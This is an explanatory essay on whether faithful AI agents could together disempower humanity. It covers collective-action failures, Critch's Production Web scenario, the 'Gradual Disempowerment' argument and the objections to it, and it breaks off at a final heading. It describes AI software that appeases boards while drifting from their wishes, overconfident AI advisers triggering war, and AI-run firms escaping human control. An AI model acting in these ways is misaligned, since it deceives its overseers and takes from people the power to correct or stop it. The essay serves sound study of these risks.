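# Collective-action failures among faithful agents as a precedent for human disempowerment by AI

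## How agents can serve their principals well and still leave all of them worse off

In a collective-action failure, each party does what is best for itself given what the others do, and all of them end up worse off than under an available alternative. Arms races and overfishing are standard examples. The parties often have others act for them, as ministers do for citizens, managers for shareholders and lawyers for clients. Economists call the one who acts the agent, and the person or body they act for the principal. Some AI researchers see these failures as a precedent for what could happen as AI systems take over the agents' work. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state step by step, without any AI system seizing power. Critics reply that AI that truly served people would warn them and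 help them make agreements.

The dispute is about faithful agents, which competently try to do what their principals want and do not deceive them. Misalignment is a gap between what an AI system pursues and what its principal wants. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, separates two uses of the word. A system may be called misaligned because it departs from a target that someone specified in advance, or because harm follows from what it does. Großmann objects that the second use turns misalignment into a catch-all explanation for failure. It would also settle the present dispute by definition, since any agents that did collective harm would count as misaligned and so could not be faithful. Calling a system misaligned therefore requires a target specified in advance and a principal whose target it is, because an AI manager can be aligned with a company's board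 but still misaligned with humanity.

### Two boards and their AI managers

Suppose two rival companies each employ an AI system as manager, and each board must choose whether people review its AI's decisions before they take effect. Review catches errors but slows the company down. The numbers below measure how well each board does overall by its own standards, with Board A's result first.

| | Board B keeps review | Board B drops review |
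|---|---|---|
| Board A keeps review | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Board A drops review | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Board B keeps review, Board A gets 4 by dropping it and 3 by keeping it. If Board B drops review, Board A gets 2 by dropping it and 1 by keeping it. Board A does better by dropping review in either case, and the same is true for Board B. So both drop review and get 2 each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had kept it. Game theorists call this outcome a Nash equilibrium because neither board can do better by changing only its own choice.

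The result is still 2 and 2 if each board hands the choice to its AI and tells it to get the best result for the company. Suppose each AI is perfectly obedient, has no goals of its own and hides nothing. It may tell its board that both companies would do better if both kept review, but it will still drop review, because that is the better choice for its principal whatever the other AI does. A cleverer AI would make the same choice faster. The result can change only if the game does, for instance if both boards can enforce a contract, if a regulator fines a company that drops review, or if the game runs for many rounds and each side can respond to the other's last move.

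*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) generalizes this point. In its model, each human principal hands all decisions to one machine agent. The agent's alignment score measures how closely its preferences match its principal's, and its capability score measures how close it comes to the best available reply to the other players. An agent that scores the maximum of 1 on both is faithful in the sense above, except that the model leaves out honesty. The paper shows that the only equilibrium of a game between two such agents can still leave their principals arbitrarily worse off than they could have been. For example, if each 3 in the table becomes 100 and each 4 becomes 101, dropping review still gains a board exactly one point whatever its rival does, but the two boards end up with 2 each when they could have had 100 each.

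The trap depends on the order of the numbers, which the example assumes. If customers paid enough extra for reviewed decisions, companies would do better to keep review, and the trap would disappear. Kulveit and colleagues instead expect companies with strict human oversight to be at a significant disadvantage. Game theory cannot establish this, because it is a prediction about markets.

### Disloyal agents are a separate problem

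The better-known problem with agents is that they may not serve their principals at all. *Agency Theory*, a review from Newcastle University, counts Michael Jensen and William Meckling's 1976 analysis of the corporation among the seminal works on this problem. In a passage quoted in Perlego's *What is the Principal-Agent Problem?*, they describe a contract under which a principal engages an agent to perform a service and delegates some decisions to the agent. They argue that if both sides look after their own interests, there is good reason to expect the agent to sometimes neglect the principal's. The principal can respond by writing better incentives into the contract or paying for monitoring, and the agent can offer a guarantee of good conduct.

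If both boards keep review but Board A's manager secretly diverts one point to itself, Board A gets 2, the same as in the race with its rival. An audit that uncovers the diversion restores the missing point, but an audit of the race would find nothing wrong, since both managers did as they were told. Sourbut and colleagues call the diversion a problem of control and the race a problem of cooperation, and solving one does not solve the other. The two can still make each other worse. Human review is a form of monitoring, so a race to drop it removes a tool the boards would need if their managers ever became disloyal.

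Much work on AI safety starts from the problem of control. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) describes AI misalignment as an instance of the principal-agent problem and lists several research programmes that use tools from the study of that problem. But Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, says that aligning one agent with one user is arguably not enough, because people's goals conflict. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) notes that a system can satisfy its specification perfectly and still take part in harmful collective dynamics.

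Plain miscoordination is a different problem. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives the example of two self-driving cars on the same road that may choose incompatible manoeuvres even though avoiding a crash is the top priority for both. Better communication would help a lot in that case, but each of the two boards would still gain by dropping review, however much they talked.

### Parfit on duties that defeat themselves

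The philosopher Derek Parfit showed that such outcomes can occur without selfishness. In *Is common-sense morality self-defeating?* (1979), he asked whether a moral theory could lead people to achieve its own aims less well, and he worked out the answer at length in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He challenged the ordinary belief that people owe more to their own children, patients, clients or fellow citizens than to strangers.

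Suppose two parents cannot communicate, and each has a child who faces two harms, one larger than the other. Each parent can save their own child from the smaller harm or the other's child from the larger one, but not both. Whatever the other parent does, a parent's own child suffers less if that parent protects it. So each protects their own child, and both children suffer the larger harm. Had each parent helped the other's child, both children would have suffered only the smaller one. Yet both parents did their whole duty as ordinary morality describes it. Parfit calls such a theory "directly collectively self-defeating". *Should Ethics Be Impersonal?* (Adams, 1989) restates his definition: if everyone successfully follows the theory, everyone's aims under it are certain to fare worse than if no one had.

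Parfit also has a version with professional agents, based on the prisoner's dilemma. In the original dilemma, the police question two suspects separately. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other gets twelve years. If both confess, they get ten years each, and if both stay silent, they get two years each. In Parfit's version, the suspects' lawyers choose. Each lawyer puts their own client first, so both clients confess and serve ten years instead of two. The lawyers are faithful agents, and so are the AI managers of the two boards.

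This problem arises only when the theory gives different people different aims, each person's success depends partly on what others do, and no one's choice influences anyone else's. Parfit thought the last condition was rare between two parties, who can usually respond to each other later, but very common in large groups. For example, if a fisherman with hungry children limits his catch to preserve the stock, his children eat a little less well, and hardly any other fishermen follow his example. The two boards are therefore best understood as a small model of an industry with many companies.

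Parfit found that a theory which gives everyone the same aim cannot defeat itself in this way. The problem comes from giving priority to one's own, and faithfulness to a single principal is a form of that priority, so more faithfulness does not help. Adams disputes Parfit's verdict that ordinary morality here "fails in its own terms", but the two children suffer the larger harm whoever is right. Parfit proposed that people give up the priority whenever enough others do so that even the children of those who hold back are better off than if nobody had. But a parent who joins still does slightly worse by their own child than one who leaves the restraint to others, so a faithful agent would need a principal who wants it to join.

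### Alexander's "Meditations on Moloch"

Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch", published on his blog Slate Star Codex in 2014, applies the same pattern to most of human history. Alexander took the name of Moloch, an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, from a poem by Allen Ginsberg and used it for competitive pressure that makes everyone sacrifice what they value. In his account, people compete for some prize, and one of them finds a way to get ahead by giving up something else of worth. Those who do the same survive and the rest drop out. In the end everyone has about the same relative position as before, and the thing they gave up is gone. In one of his fourteen examples, rats on a crowded island stop making art because the families that spend all their time on food outbreed the ones that do not.

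The world is not as bad as that, and Alexander offers four reasons: spare resources, physical limits on how far competition can go, competition that happens to reward serving people, and coordination. His central claim is that technology weakens these restraints. A coffee plantation has to treat its pickers tolerably while it needs them, but not once a robot can pick coffee more cheaply. He trusts coordination most, but the governments that provide it also compete. He ends by hoping for a superintelligent AI that shares human values and is strong enough to suppress all competition. That remedy does not address a world of many AI systems that each serve a different owner.

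The essay is uneven as evidence about faithful agents. Some of Alexander's examples, such as the rats and the cancer cells, have no principals. Officials who give companies subsidies in return for campaign donations are serving themselves, so they illustrate disloyalty. His best example is the United States Congress. He cites polls in which 9% of Americans approved of Congress, while 62% of those who could name their own representative approved of that person. Voters seem to have been fairly content with their own agents but unhappy with what those agents produced together.

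Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander is too pessimistic because he seems to assume that people are 100% selfish, and that lowering the figure to 95% is about enough to change the outlook. Suppose each of the two boards values a point for its rival at a twentieth of a point for itself. If the rival keeps review, keeping it is now worth 3.15 and dropping it 4.05, so the board still drops it. The choice changes only when a rival's point counts for at least half of one's own. Nintil's argument is stronger when one sacrifice helps thousands of people, because even a slight concern for each of them adds up. But Parfit's parents are not selfish, and neither is an AI agent that wants nothing for itself, so the outcome depends on how much weight the principals want their agents to give to outsiders.

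In a 2025 paper, Batu El and James Zou applied Alexander's name for the problem, Moloch, to language models that compete for audiences. Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* discusses the paper.

### Losing wealth and losing power

A fall from 3 to 2 in the boards' table could mean lower profits or less control over the company, and the table doesn't specify which. The distinction is central to the AI debate because disempowerment is the loss of the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, and a person can become poorer or less safe without losing that ability.

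Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, starts from two notions of power. Power-over is the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not. Power-to is the capacity to do a broad range of things. He then distinguishes three ways in which people could lose out to AI:

- Domination means that AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. Legitimacy matters here: a basketball coach who directs a willing team for its own good has power over the players and does not disempower them.
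- Incapacitation means that people lose the capacity to build good lives for themselves, which includes getting food and shelter and forming social ties.
- Disenfranchisement means that humans lack influence over the shape of civilisation, however comfortable they may be.

These distinctions undermine the argument that AI will become powerful and humans must therefore become weak. Unlike domination, power-to doesn't require a victim. A researcher who cures cancer, for example, grows rich and gives many others longer lives. The usual reasons for expecting AI systems to gain power concern power-to, so Bales concludes that the argument uses "power" in two senses. To repair it, one has to show that AI would also gain power over people, or would acquire or use its capacities in ways that deprive people, for example by taking scarce land or energy.

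Bales writes about takeover and assumes that the AI systems involved seek power and care nothing for human flourishing. He briefly grants that many systems with modest goals might together incapacitate or disenfranchise people without aiming to, which is the possibility that matters for faithful agents, but he leaves it for another paper.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth, and may even grow richer, while their share of influence shrinks. For instance, citizens still vote, but AI systems write the laws, run the administration and advise the politicians, so votes have less and less effect. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich, because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. In Bales's terms, the relative form is close to disenfranchisement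 alone, and the absolute form adds incapacitation.

Relative disempowerment is hard to represent in a table of payoffs. If everyone grows richer as their influence shrinks, they are all worse off only if each of them values the lost influence more than the extra money. Some people would, but others might gladly give up influence for money. Relative disempowerment could therefore happen without a collective-action failure, and most collective-action failures disempower nobody.

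### Four questions for every precedent

A historical case is relevant to faithful AI only to the extent that it resembles the situation people fear. Four questions help establish how close the resemblance is.

1. Did the agents really act for their principals? A general who exaggerates a threat to win a larger budget is evidence about disloyalty. The case is a precedent to the extent that loyal agents in the same position would have produced the same result.

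2. Did every principal lose? In an example from Sourbut and colleagues, two self-driving cars choose between a fast road worth 6 and a scenic road worth 2, with a penalty of 3 each if both take the fast one. Both take it and get 3 each. Had they split up, the average would have been 4, but the car on the scenic road would have got only 2. The total fell and one party still came out ahead, so this is no collective-action failure. In politics the comparable outcome is power concentration, in which most people lose influence and a few keep or gain it.

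3. Did the principals lose control, or only wealth and safety? Two states that spend heavily on missiles may both be poorer and in more danger, and both still govern themselves.

4. Did anyone repair the loss, and how? Parfit sorted the remedies into political ones, which forbid or penalise the self-serving choice, and moral ones, which make people trustworthy enough to keep a conditional promise or unwilling to profit from the restraint of others. He added that a remedy is itself something from which everyone benefits whether or not they help to bring it about, so the same trap can block the way out. Political remedies also take votes, money or force, and people who had lost control would be short of all three.

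## The case that faithful AI systems could disempower people together

Some researchers argue that competition between companies and between states can cause people to lose control even if nobody, human or machine, intends it. In 2021, the AI researcher Andrew Critch wrote the best-known story illustrating this position, and in 2025 Kulveit and five co-authors developed it into a general argument.

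### Critch's Production Web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells several stories in which humanity dies out because of AI, although no single person or system is the cause. "Multipolar" describes a world with several AI-enabled powers instead of one.

Version 1a of the main story begins with a new algorithm that combines language and planning. Technology companies use it to build software assistants for managers, which analyse a company's cash flows, working methods and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers soon find they can let the software direct their staff. Companies in nearly every industry adopt it, and those that hold back face growing pressure as they begin to fall behind. Some companies even replace their chief executives.

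The most automated companies negotiate and deliver faster than the others, and they increasingly trade among themselves. These companies include suppliers of materials, builders, utilities and a new kind of manufacturer whose robots can make almost anything. Together they form a network that can operate without input from any other company, which Critch calls the production web. One member develops an engineering assistant that can improve the management software itself. Within a few years, machines do all the work at most of these companies, and the staff have left with generous retirement packages.

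At first people benefit, because goods and services are plentiful and very cheap. But the companies switch to purely digital currencies because banks run by humans are too slow, and regulators lose the paper trail they need for audits. Worried board members can no longer tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. The courts are little help, since competition law is concerned with harm to consumers, and consumers are getting plenty of cheap goods. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies no longer have to please anyone, and they use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until humans cannot survive.

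Critch then changes the details twice.

| | Version 1a | Version 1b | Version 1c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs that companies automate first | Management | Engineering | Management |
| Banks | Companies stop using them | As in 1a | Some automate and keep the companies as customers |
| Governments | They cannot follow what the companies do | As in 1a | They demand detailed reports, then compete to loosen their rules |
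| Ending | Extinction | Extinction | Extinction |

Version 1c is the most useful here because people and institutions respond in it. Governments require the companies and their banks to report how they spend money and how their objectives will benefit society. Some countries then relax these rules to attract the companies, and those countries' economies boom. The stricter countries must follow or decline in importance. Some citizens ask their governments to shut the production web down, but the governments find no way to do it without a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

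### Robust agent-agnostic processes

Critch thinks the ending stays the same because all three versions involve the same pressure to produce. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to play out the same way whichever agents carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is also agent-agnostic, since different people can lead at different times and the group still gets there.

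According to Critch, a process this robust probably has a control loop, a mechanism that corrects departures from its course. In the Production Web, the loop is competition. Companies bypass banks that stay slow and keep using banks that automate, so machines end up managing the money either way. Similarly, both boards in the earlier example would drop review whether their managers were machines or equally obedient humans.

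Aligning or shutting down one AI system or company might therefore achieve little, since another could take over its part. Critch suggests that changing the whole arrangement may even be easier, just as it can be easier to talk an entire group out of a restaurant than to talk one member out of it. He wants to reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level and introduce more cooperative ways of doing business, though he says more work is needed to establish what level is tolerable. He also wants AI systems to have strong preferences against marginalising people, and considers both remedies arguably necessary.

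He makes the same point about war. Two countries threaten to annihilate any attacker and build systems to detect attacks. In one version the systems retaliate automatically, and in the other human officers have public instructions to retaliate when a system reports an attack. In both versions, one system malfunctions and everyone dies. Human review makes no difference because the officers are instructed to act on the system's report. More reliable detectors would reduce the danger, but each country would still be using threats to deter the other.

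These stories are weak evidence. Critch wrote all the versions, so their common ending illustrates what he means by robustness but gives no independent reason to expect that ending in real markets. He suggests that readers who find the stories easy to imagine probably find the market forces in them realistic. But he also cites policy research that found precedents for races to the top and to the middle, and that expects competition to work differently across industries.

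It is also doubtful whether the software in the Production Web is faithful. Critch says that its true objectives are large, opaque networks of parameters, which developers tuned to produce good business results. If it merely appeases a board while pursuing something else, it is misaligned with that board. If each company's software instead pursued exactly what its board wanted, companies would still have reason to adopt it, the most automated ones would prefer to trade with each other, and countries would be tempted to loosen their rules to attract them. The extinction at the end would be harder to explain, because board members need air and water too, and faithful software would warn them and look for a way to stop the depletion. With faithful software, the story is therefore more convincing as an account of people losing control than of people dying out.

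### The six claims of *Gradual Disempowerment*

Kulveit and colleagues do not need opaque objectives for their argument. They start from the reasons why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do, and they make six claims:

1. Large societal systems such as economies and governments are roughly aligned with human interests.
2. People keep them that way partly by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems cannot run without human labour and thinking.
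3. Systems that depend less on people and more on AI will serve people less well.
4. AI may outcompete people for key roles partly because it follows directions more ruthlessly. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI will produce more of them.
5. Misalignment with human interests in one system can spread to others, for example when rich companies influence governments.
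6. People could therefore become disempowered, perhaps permanently, and in the extreme case humanity could die out.

The first claim needs the word "roughly" because existing institutions also produce wars and pollution. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that has published a profile of the problem, defends the claim by pointing out that populations have grown, become richer and lived longer.

The second and most distinctive claim is that institutions' need for human participation has steered them as surely as deliberate acts such as voting and buying. Kulveit and colleagues think people overlook this influence because they have never lived without it. A government that needs its people as soldiers, clerks and taxpayers has a reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content, whatever its leaders think of them. David Duvenaud, a co-author, wrote in a comment on the forum LessWrong that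 bureaucracies and corporations have always had to keep some people well enough to run them. This need never firmly limited how badly they could treat people, but it gave those people some bargaining power. AI that does the same work would take that power away even if it carried out its instructions faithfully.

In the third and fifth claims, an economy or a state is misaligned with the people who live in it, though each AI system inside it may still serve its own principal well.

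### Pressure on companies and states

Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition would lead institutions to give up human participation. They expect AI to make better and faster decisions about investment, supply and the use of resources, so companies would gain by giving it authority as well as routine work. States would face similar pressure, since a government that keeps slower human procedures risks falling behind economically and militarily. The paper suggests that officials might come to see human decision-making as "an inefficiency or security risk".

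Handing over authority may not feel like a loss at first. In the sequence that 80,000 Hours describes, the first companies and politicians to rely on AI gain from it. A financial firm's trading systems beat human traders, and a politician's AI advisers help win an election. Their success encourages competitors to copy them. Later, a board overrules its AI and the share price plummets, because the AI had the better strategy. Officials find they no longer understand the systems behind public services well enough to change them successfully. Signs that the systems are pursuing measures of success that don't quite match what is good for people appear only after that.

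The last stage complicates the claim that the agents are faithful. If a board really wants a high share price, an AI that raises it is doing what its principal wants, even if other people suffer, and the case supports the position discussed here. But the board may want something else and use the share price only as a measure of it. An AI that raises the price at the expense of that aim is misaligned with the board. This is the familiar problem of giving an agent the wrong target, and better alignment might solve it.

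Kulveit and colleagues discuss remedies, including laws that require human oversight and progressive taxes on revenue from AI. But a company or country that adopts such limits alone is at a disadvantage to rivals that don't. The competition that the remedies are meant to restrain therefore also discourages companies and countries from adopting them, unless enough of them do so together.

### Why aligning each system may not be enough

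Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions will not prevent disempowerment. This is the point of the two boards' table applied to a whole society, with the added claim that the parties lose influence.

Whether the argument requires misalignment depends on what "aligned" means. In a discussion below Tom Davidson's critical post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit said he meant it in a fairly ordinary sense, in which an aligned AI does what its developer wants and approves, and settles conflicts between those wants in a way that isn't egregiously bad. He accepted that his argument does depend on misalignment if "aligned" means carrying out what humanity as a whole would want after ideal reflection. His claim is therefore about AI that serves particular developers and institutions, not AI aligned with humanity in that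 more demanding sense.

Duvenaud goes further and considers a world where everyone has a fully aligned AI representative. He doubts that this would be enough to solve the important collective-action problems in people's favour, though he says he isn't certain. He thinks it depends on whether such problems get easier or harder when everyone becomes smarter at the same time.

His example is a group of neighbouring states in an arms race, each with a highly capable AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, but they might also compete to be the first to commit to a position they can't retreat from, so that the other side has to give way. The states with less capable diplomats might refuse a complicated power-sharing agreement because they fear it would eventually leave them powerless. Any of this could happen even if every diplomat faithfully served its own state.

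Duvenaud also compares people's future position to monkeys living in a valuable forest next to a human city. Some of the monkeys have human representatives who sincerely argue for their interests. Other humans, and some companies and governments, care only about their own growth and security. The representatives can see what is happening, but they cannot always make money as effectively as people with no monkeys to look after, and they become a small, weak constituency. Companies bid enormous sums for the forest, and the government taxes the land. Eventually even the monkeys with investments have to sell, and then go broke paying rent.

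The comparison shows how loyal representatives could lose to competitors who represent nobody. But the city is not a world of purely faithful agents, because some of its humans serve no monkey. Their counterparts would be AI systems or AI-run organisations that work for no person, and one would have to explain how these came to exist and own so much. Duvenaud admits that the scenario has many interacting parts and invites others to say where it fails to match reality.

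His overall outlook is bleaker than these hedged comments might suggest. In an August 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, he argued that people could lose control of the future even if AI systems faithfully followed their operators' goals. He put the probability of "doom", meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values, at 70–80% by 2100. That figure is his personal judgement, not evidence that faithful agents would fail to reach agreements.

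### Why leaders might fail to agree

If the main companies and governments could make and enforce an agreement to keep people in control, competition would no longer force them to give up authority. Davidson finds it hard to see why the few dozen people who run them would fail to do this. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* replied in the comments with two reasons.

One obstacle to cooperation is that there is usually no clearly correct way to split the gains. Suppose two countries would be 10 points better off in total if they slowed their race. The leading country demands 7 points because it is giving up a lead, and the other demands 5 because it thinks an equal split is fair. Their demands add up to 12, so they make no deal, although a split of 6 and 4 would have been better for both than the race. Loyal negotiators can still fail in this way, because each has a reason to hold out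 for its own side and may overestimate how far the other will give way.

The other reason is that leaders may trade long-term control for present power. The co-author imagines someone who agrees to be rich and powerful for a hundred years, and then to let their AI take over their domain and do as it pleases. Once some people accept such bargains, others face pressure to do the same, because anyone who falls too far behind now will have no influence to protect later. Even a leader who cares about the distant future might then have to act like one who doesn't. The co-author thinks this is already happening in the race to develop AI.

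A leader who willingly makes this bargain may not lose anything. Someone who cares only about the next hundred years gets what they wanted, and the people who come afterwards bear the loss. The collective-action failure is the pressure on everyone else. Davidson objected that the story involves misalignment, since a leader could hand over to an AI that kept representing their interests. The co-author denied this, saying that circumstances can force people to choose between short-term and long-term aims, but then named a deeper worry: safe AI may perform much worse than unsafe AI, so that competition stops people from using alignment methods they already have. The agents would not be faithful in that case, so this worry belongs to a different argument.

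Davidson had also tried to make the best case against his own view, and he listed further obstacles:

- The people who would have to agree may number in the hundreds, once one counts senior staff at AI companies, owners and the officials who check each other's power in a democracy.
- They may not expect to die or suffer personally, so their selfish reasons to act are weak.
- They may adopt ideologies which deny that anything of value is being lost, or that anyone can prevent it.
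- Some may refuse even a deal that benefits both sides because they cannot forgive what the other side has done. Davidson mentions Israel and Palestine, and Russia and Ukraine.
- A truly binding commitment might require countries to hand military power to AI, which they would be wary of doing.

He also raises a problem of verification. Before Country A relies on a promise made by Country B's AI, its own AI would want to inspect the other system's code and training data for hidden instructions. Country B refuses because the inspecting AI might pass Country B's secrets to Country A. That fear is reasonable if the inspector is faithful, since a faithful inspector reports what its principal wants to know. Both countries would need an inspector they could trust to withhold information from its own side, or a technical method that reveals only whether the promise is sound.

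Davidson wrote this list for a scenario in which the AI systems are somewhat misaligned with their users, and some items would not apply if the systems were faithful. For instance, a truthful adviser could challenge a comforting ideology. Fears of espionage and disputes about how to divide the gains would remain. How much they matter depends on how hard it is to coordinate, which Duvenaud regards as the main question. He thinks people might be fine if agreements are easy to reach and enforce, but if they are hard, people might be disempowered even though they understand exactly what is happening.

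### The argument in five premises

The whole case can be reduced to five premises:

1. Competition rewards principals who give AI more authority and review its decisions less.
2. Each principal prefers to match its rivals rather than hold back alone.
3. Each AI does what its own principal asks.
4. The principals fail to make or enforce an agreement to hold back.
5. They cannot regain authority once they have given it up.

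The first three premises imply a race to hand over authority, the fourth implies that nobody stops it, and the fifth implies that the result is permanent. The argument applies first to companies and governments, because they are the principals who decide how much authority to hand over. To conclude that people in general lose influence, one must add that institutions no longer need them, as Kulveit and colleagues argue. A further question is whether a few owners and officials would keep control when everyone else had lost it.

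Historical precedents bear mainly on premises 2 and 4. Arms races, overfishing and tax competition can show whether principals with loyal agents match their rivals, and how often they agree on something better. History is a poorer guide to premise 1, because the advantage of removing human review depends on what AI can do and what customers, courts and armies will accept. Premise 3 is an assumption, made to explore what would follow if developers solved the problem of disloyal AI.

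Premise 5 needs separate support, because states that waste money on an arms race and fishermen who ruin a fishery still have the means to repair the damage. The premise is also harder to defend for faithful AI than for disloyal AI, because a faithful system would hand authority back when its principal asked. Something other than the AI's refusal must therefore prevent recovery. The principal might no longer understand the work well enough to take it back, or might expect to be ruined by rivals if it did. Or the people who want control returned might not be the AI's principals, in which case the AI would be faithfully serving someone else.

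## The case that faithful AI systems would prevent it

Critch published the Production Web story on 31 March 2021, and several AI researchers objected to it in the comments. They accepted that competition would push companies to automate, but doubted that people would lose control if each AI really served its owner, because such an AI would warn its owner and help look for a way to prevent it. In 2025, Tom Davidson and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt raised similar objections to *Gradual Disempowerment*.

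### What an aligned company would do with its money

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano began by asking why each company in Critch's story would be roughly "maximizing production", as Critch put it, if its AI was aligned with the shareholders. A company run by faithful AI would also automate fully, trade with the most efficient suppliers and reinvest heavily, but it would do so to let its shareholders spend more later. Christiano argued that people could still decide what to do with the proceeds, even though competition may determine how much companies produce and save. People who trade with each other today face the same pressure, and most of what they make still ends up as things people want.

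Christiano asked Critch to describe the decisions an aligned AI chief executive makes as its company stops benefiting people. The AI might hand over to a successor that isn't aligned, but that would be an ordinary failure of alignment. Or it might fear losing to companies that spend nothing on people. In that case, he asked why it couldn't keep earning as before and still let the shareholders decide how to use the money, since he thought serving people would cost very little.

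He had the same difficulty with the ending, in which the machines still get electricity and new factories while food and oxygen run out. He thought an aligned AI would warn the board long before that, since the outcome would be catastrophic for the AI's aims too.

Critch answered that by then the board would have given up such conversations. At first the AI meets the board regularly so that the directors can correct it. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without meeting first. The AI may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to strike a bargain, and Critch mentions antitrust law as one obstacle.

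Christiano replied that this AI is plainly misaligned. It keeps the board happy with each decision while drifting further from what the board really wants, which is what alignment research tries to prevent. His argument is stronger on extinction, because an AI doesn't need regular meetings to know that its directors want to survive. Critch's answer is more convincing for subtler wishes, such as how much profit the directors would give up to save a factory town, because an AI could easily misjudge those without asking.

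Another commenter thought the two men might be imagining different kinds of meeting. An AI that needs only a couple of days of checking and correction by a small team is only slightly misaligned. If the checks take a large share of the effort spent training it, Christiano's description fits better.

Another comment answered the question of how a company could use its resources against its shareholders. A company can raise its share price by poisoning the place where a shareholder lives, or by destroying a competitor in which they also own shares. An AI that faithfully maximises the share price would do both. Whether the AI is misaligned depends on whether its principal is the company or the shareholders.

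Critch also suggested that the parts of each society devoted to production might cooperate so well that they overwhelm those societies. Christiano asked for an example and considered what would happen if American and Chinese widget makers shared their methods. Widgets would get cheaper, but an American firm that gave its methods away would do worse than one that sold them. Competition would therefore favour selling, which is also better for the United States. Critch replied that highly automated companies are better negotiators and could find deals that profit both sides. He expected them to succeed at bargaining over simple aims, such as output, but to fail over complicated ones, such as protecting human values. If he is right, better negotiators alone would not save people, but he gave no evidence that bargaining succeeds or fails according to how complicated the aim is.

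### Why a few great powers might stop the race

In 2021 the researcher Carl Shulman applied the argument to governments instead of companies. At the time, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan together produced more than $40 trillion a year and China more than $14 trillion, and AI and computing were even more concentrated. These powers regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. He argued that if their AI advisers were aligned well enough not to lie blatantly about a coming catastrophe, they would tell leaders that war or unregulated AI havens could kill them and everyone else.

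Shulman argued that within a country, faithful AI systems would help the government detect and suppress any attempt by an AI company or its products to overthrow it. Internationally, he thought the leading powers were few enough to bargain with each other and strong enough to give up a lot for safety while staying ahead of smaller rivals.

He compared their motive to the wish to avoid nuclear war. Leaders who avoid a nuclear war save their own lives, whereas a government that cuts emissions pays now for benefits that go largely to foreigners and later generations. On this view, overfishing and climate policy are poor guides to how governments would respond to an AI threat, because failure in those cases did not threaten the people in charge with imminent death.

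A commenter who had made the same comparison added that the many nuclear near misses suggest a strong pressure away from the worst outcome, since by chance alone one of them would probably have led to war. But some near misses depended on individuals. The commenter named Stanislav Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov, two Soviet officers whose caution may have prevented a nuclear exchange. Automating their jobs would remove that kind of safeguard unless the AI was equally cautious.

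The nuclear comparison fits extinction better than disempowerment. In relative disempowerment people stay comfortable, so leaders have no imminent death to fear. A comment below *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that advisers, too, are more likely to give sufficient warning of a future in which everyone dies than of one that is merely much worse than it could have been.

Shulman set two limits on his claim. The United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks and wreck the world even with aligned advisers, though he thought they probably wouldn't. His argument would also weaken if AI let tiny companies and countries match the great powers in AI or weapons of mass destruction before those powers could prevent it. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* similarly concludes that people could survive with several superintelligent systems under human control if there are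 only a few, such as a handful controlled by a few governments.

### Sincere advisers who are wrong

An honest adviser can also be mistaken. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* includes the "Flash War", a story in which a faulty attack detector starts a war that kills everyone. One commenter rewrote the story to test Shulman's claim.

In the new version, leaders hand most military decisions to AI systems because they wrongly believe the systems are extremely good at making them. The systems mostly want what their leaders want, but they are poor at bargaining and uncertain how determined the other side is. They recommend committing to retaliate at the slightest provocation. They explain these commitments openly and tell their leaders, sincerely, that they won't lead to catastrophe. Then something triggers the commitments and war begins. It moves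 too fast for the leaders to intervene, or they decide that their best hope is to keep relying on the AI, and the fighting continues until civilisation collapses or humanity dies out, even though nobody has lied or knowingly taken a huge risk.

Shulman found it implausible that leaders would need to irreversibly hand over so much to such incompetent systems. An AI good enough to control nuclear weapons without human direction should not be terrible at forecasting the danger. He said bargaining could still break down and destroy both sides, but on average this shouldn't surprise leaders, because their AI should have given them well-calibrated odds, meaning that events it gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time.

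The other commenter was less sure. Leaders might see an AI outperform people in many fields and assume it was also better at managing a crisis. Competition might make them deploy it before anyone had tested that assumption. Leaders have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies in the past. Testing whether an AI is competent in a crisis may take years of research, including realistic simulations of conflict between AI systems.

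In *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Hua considers overconfidence a more natural trait for an AI to acquire than a fully developed plan to deceive people. He suggests measuring it with forecasting questions, but worries that an AI could forecast world events well and still misjudge how reliable its own work is. That would undermine Shulman's reply, because the leaders in the Flash War need their AI to judge its own advice correctly.

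The advisers in this story are not competent enough to count as faithful agents, but they would pass a test for loyalty or honesty.

### Asking AI to design the cooperation

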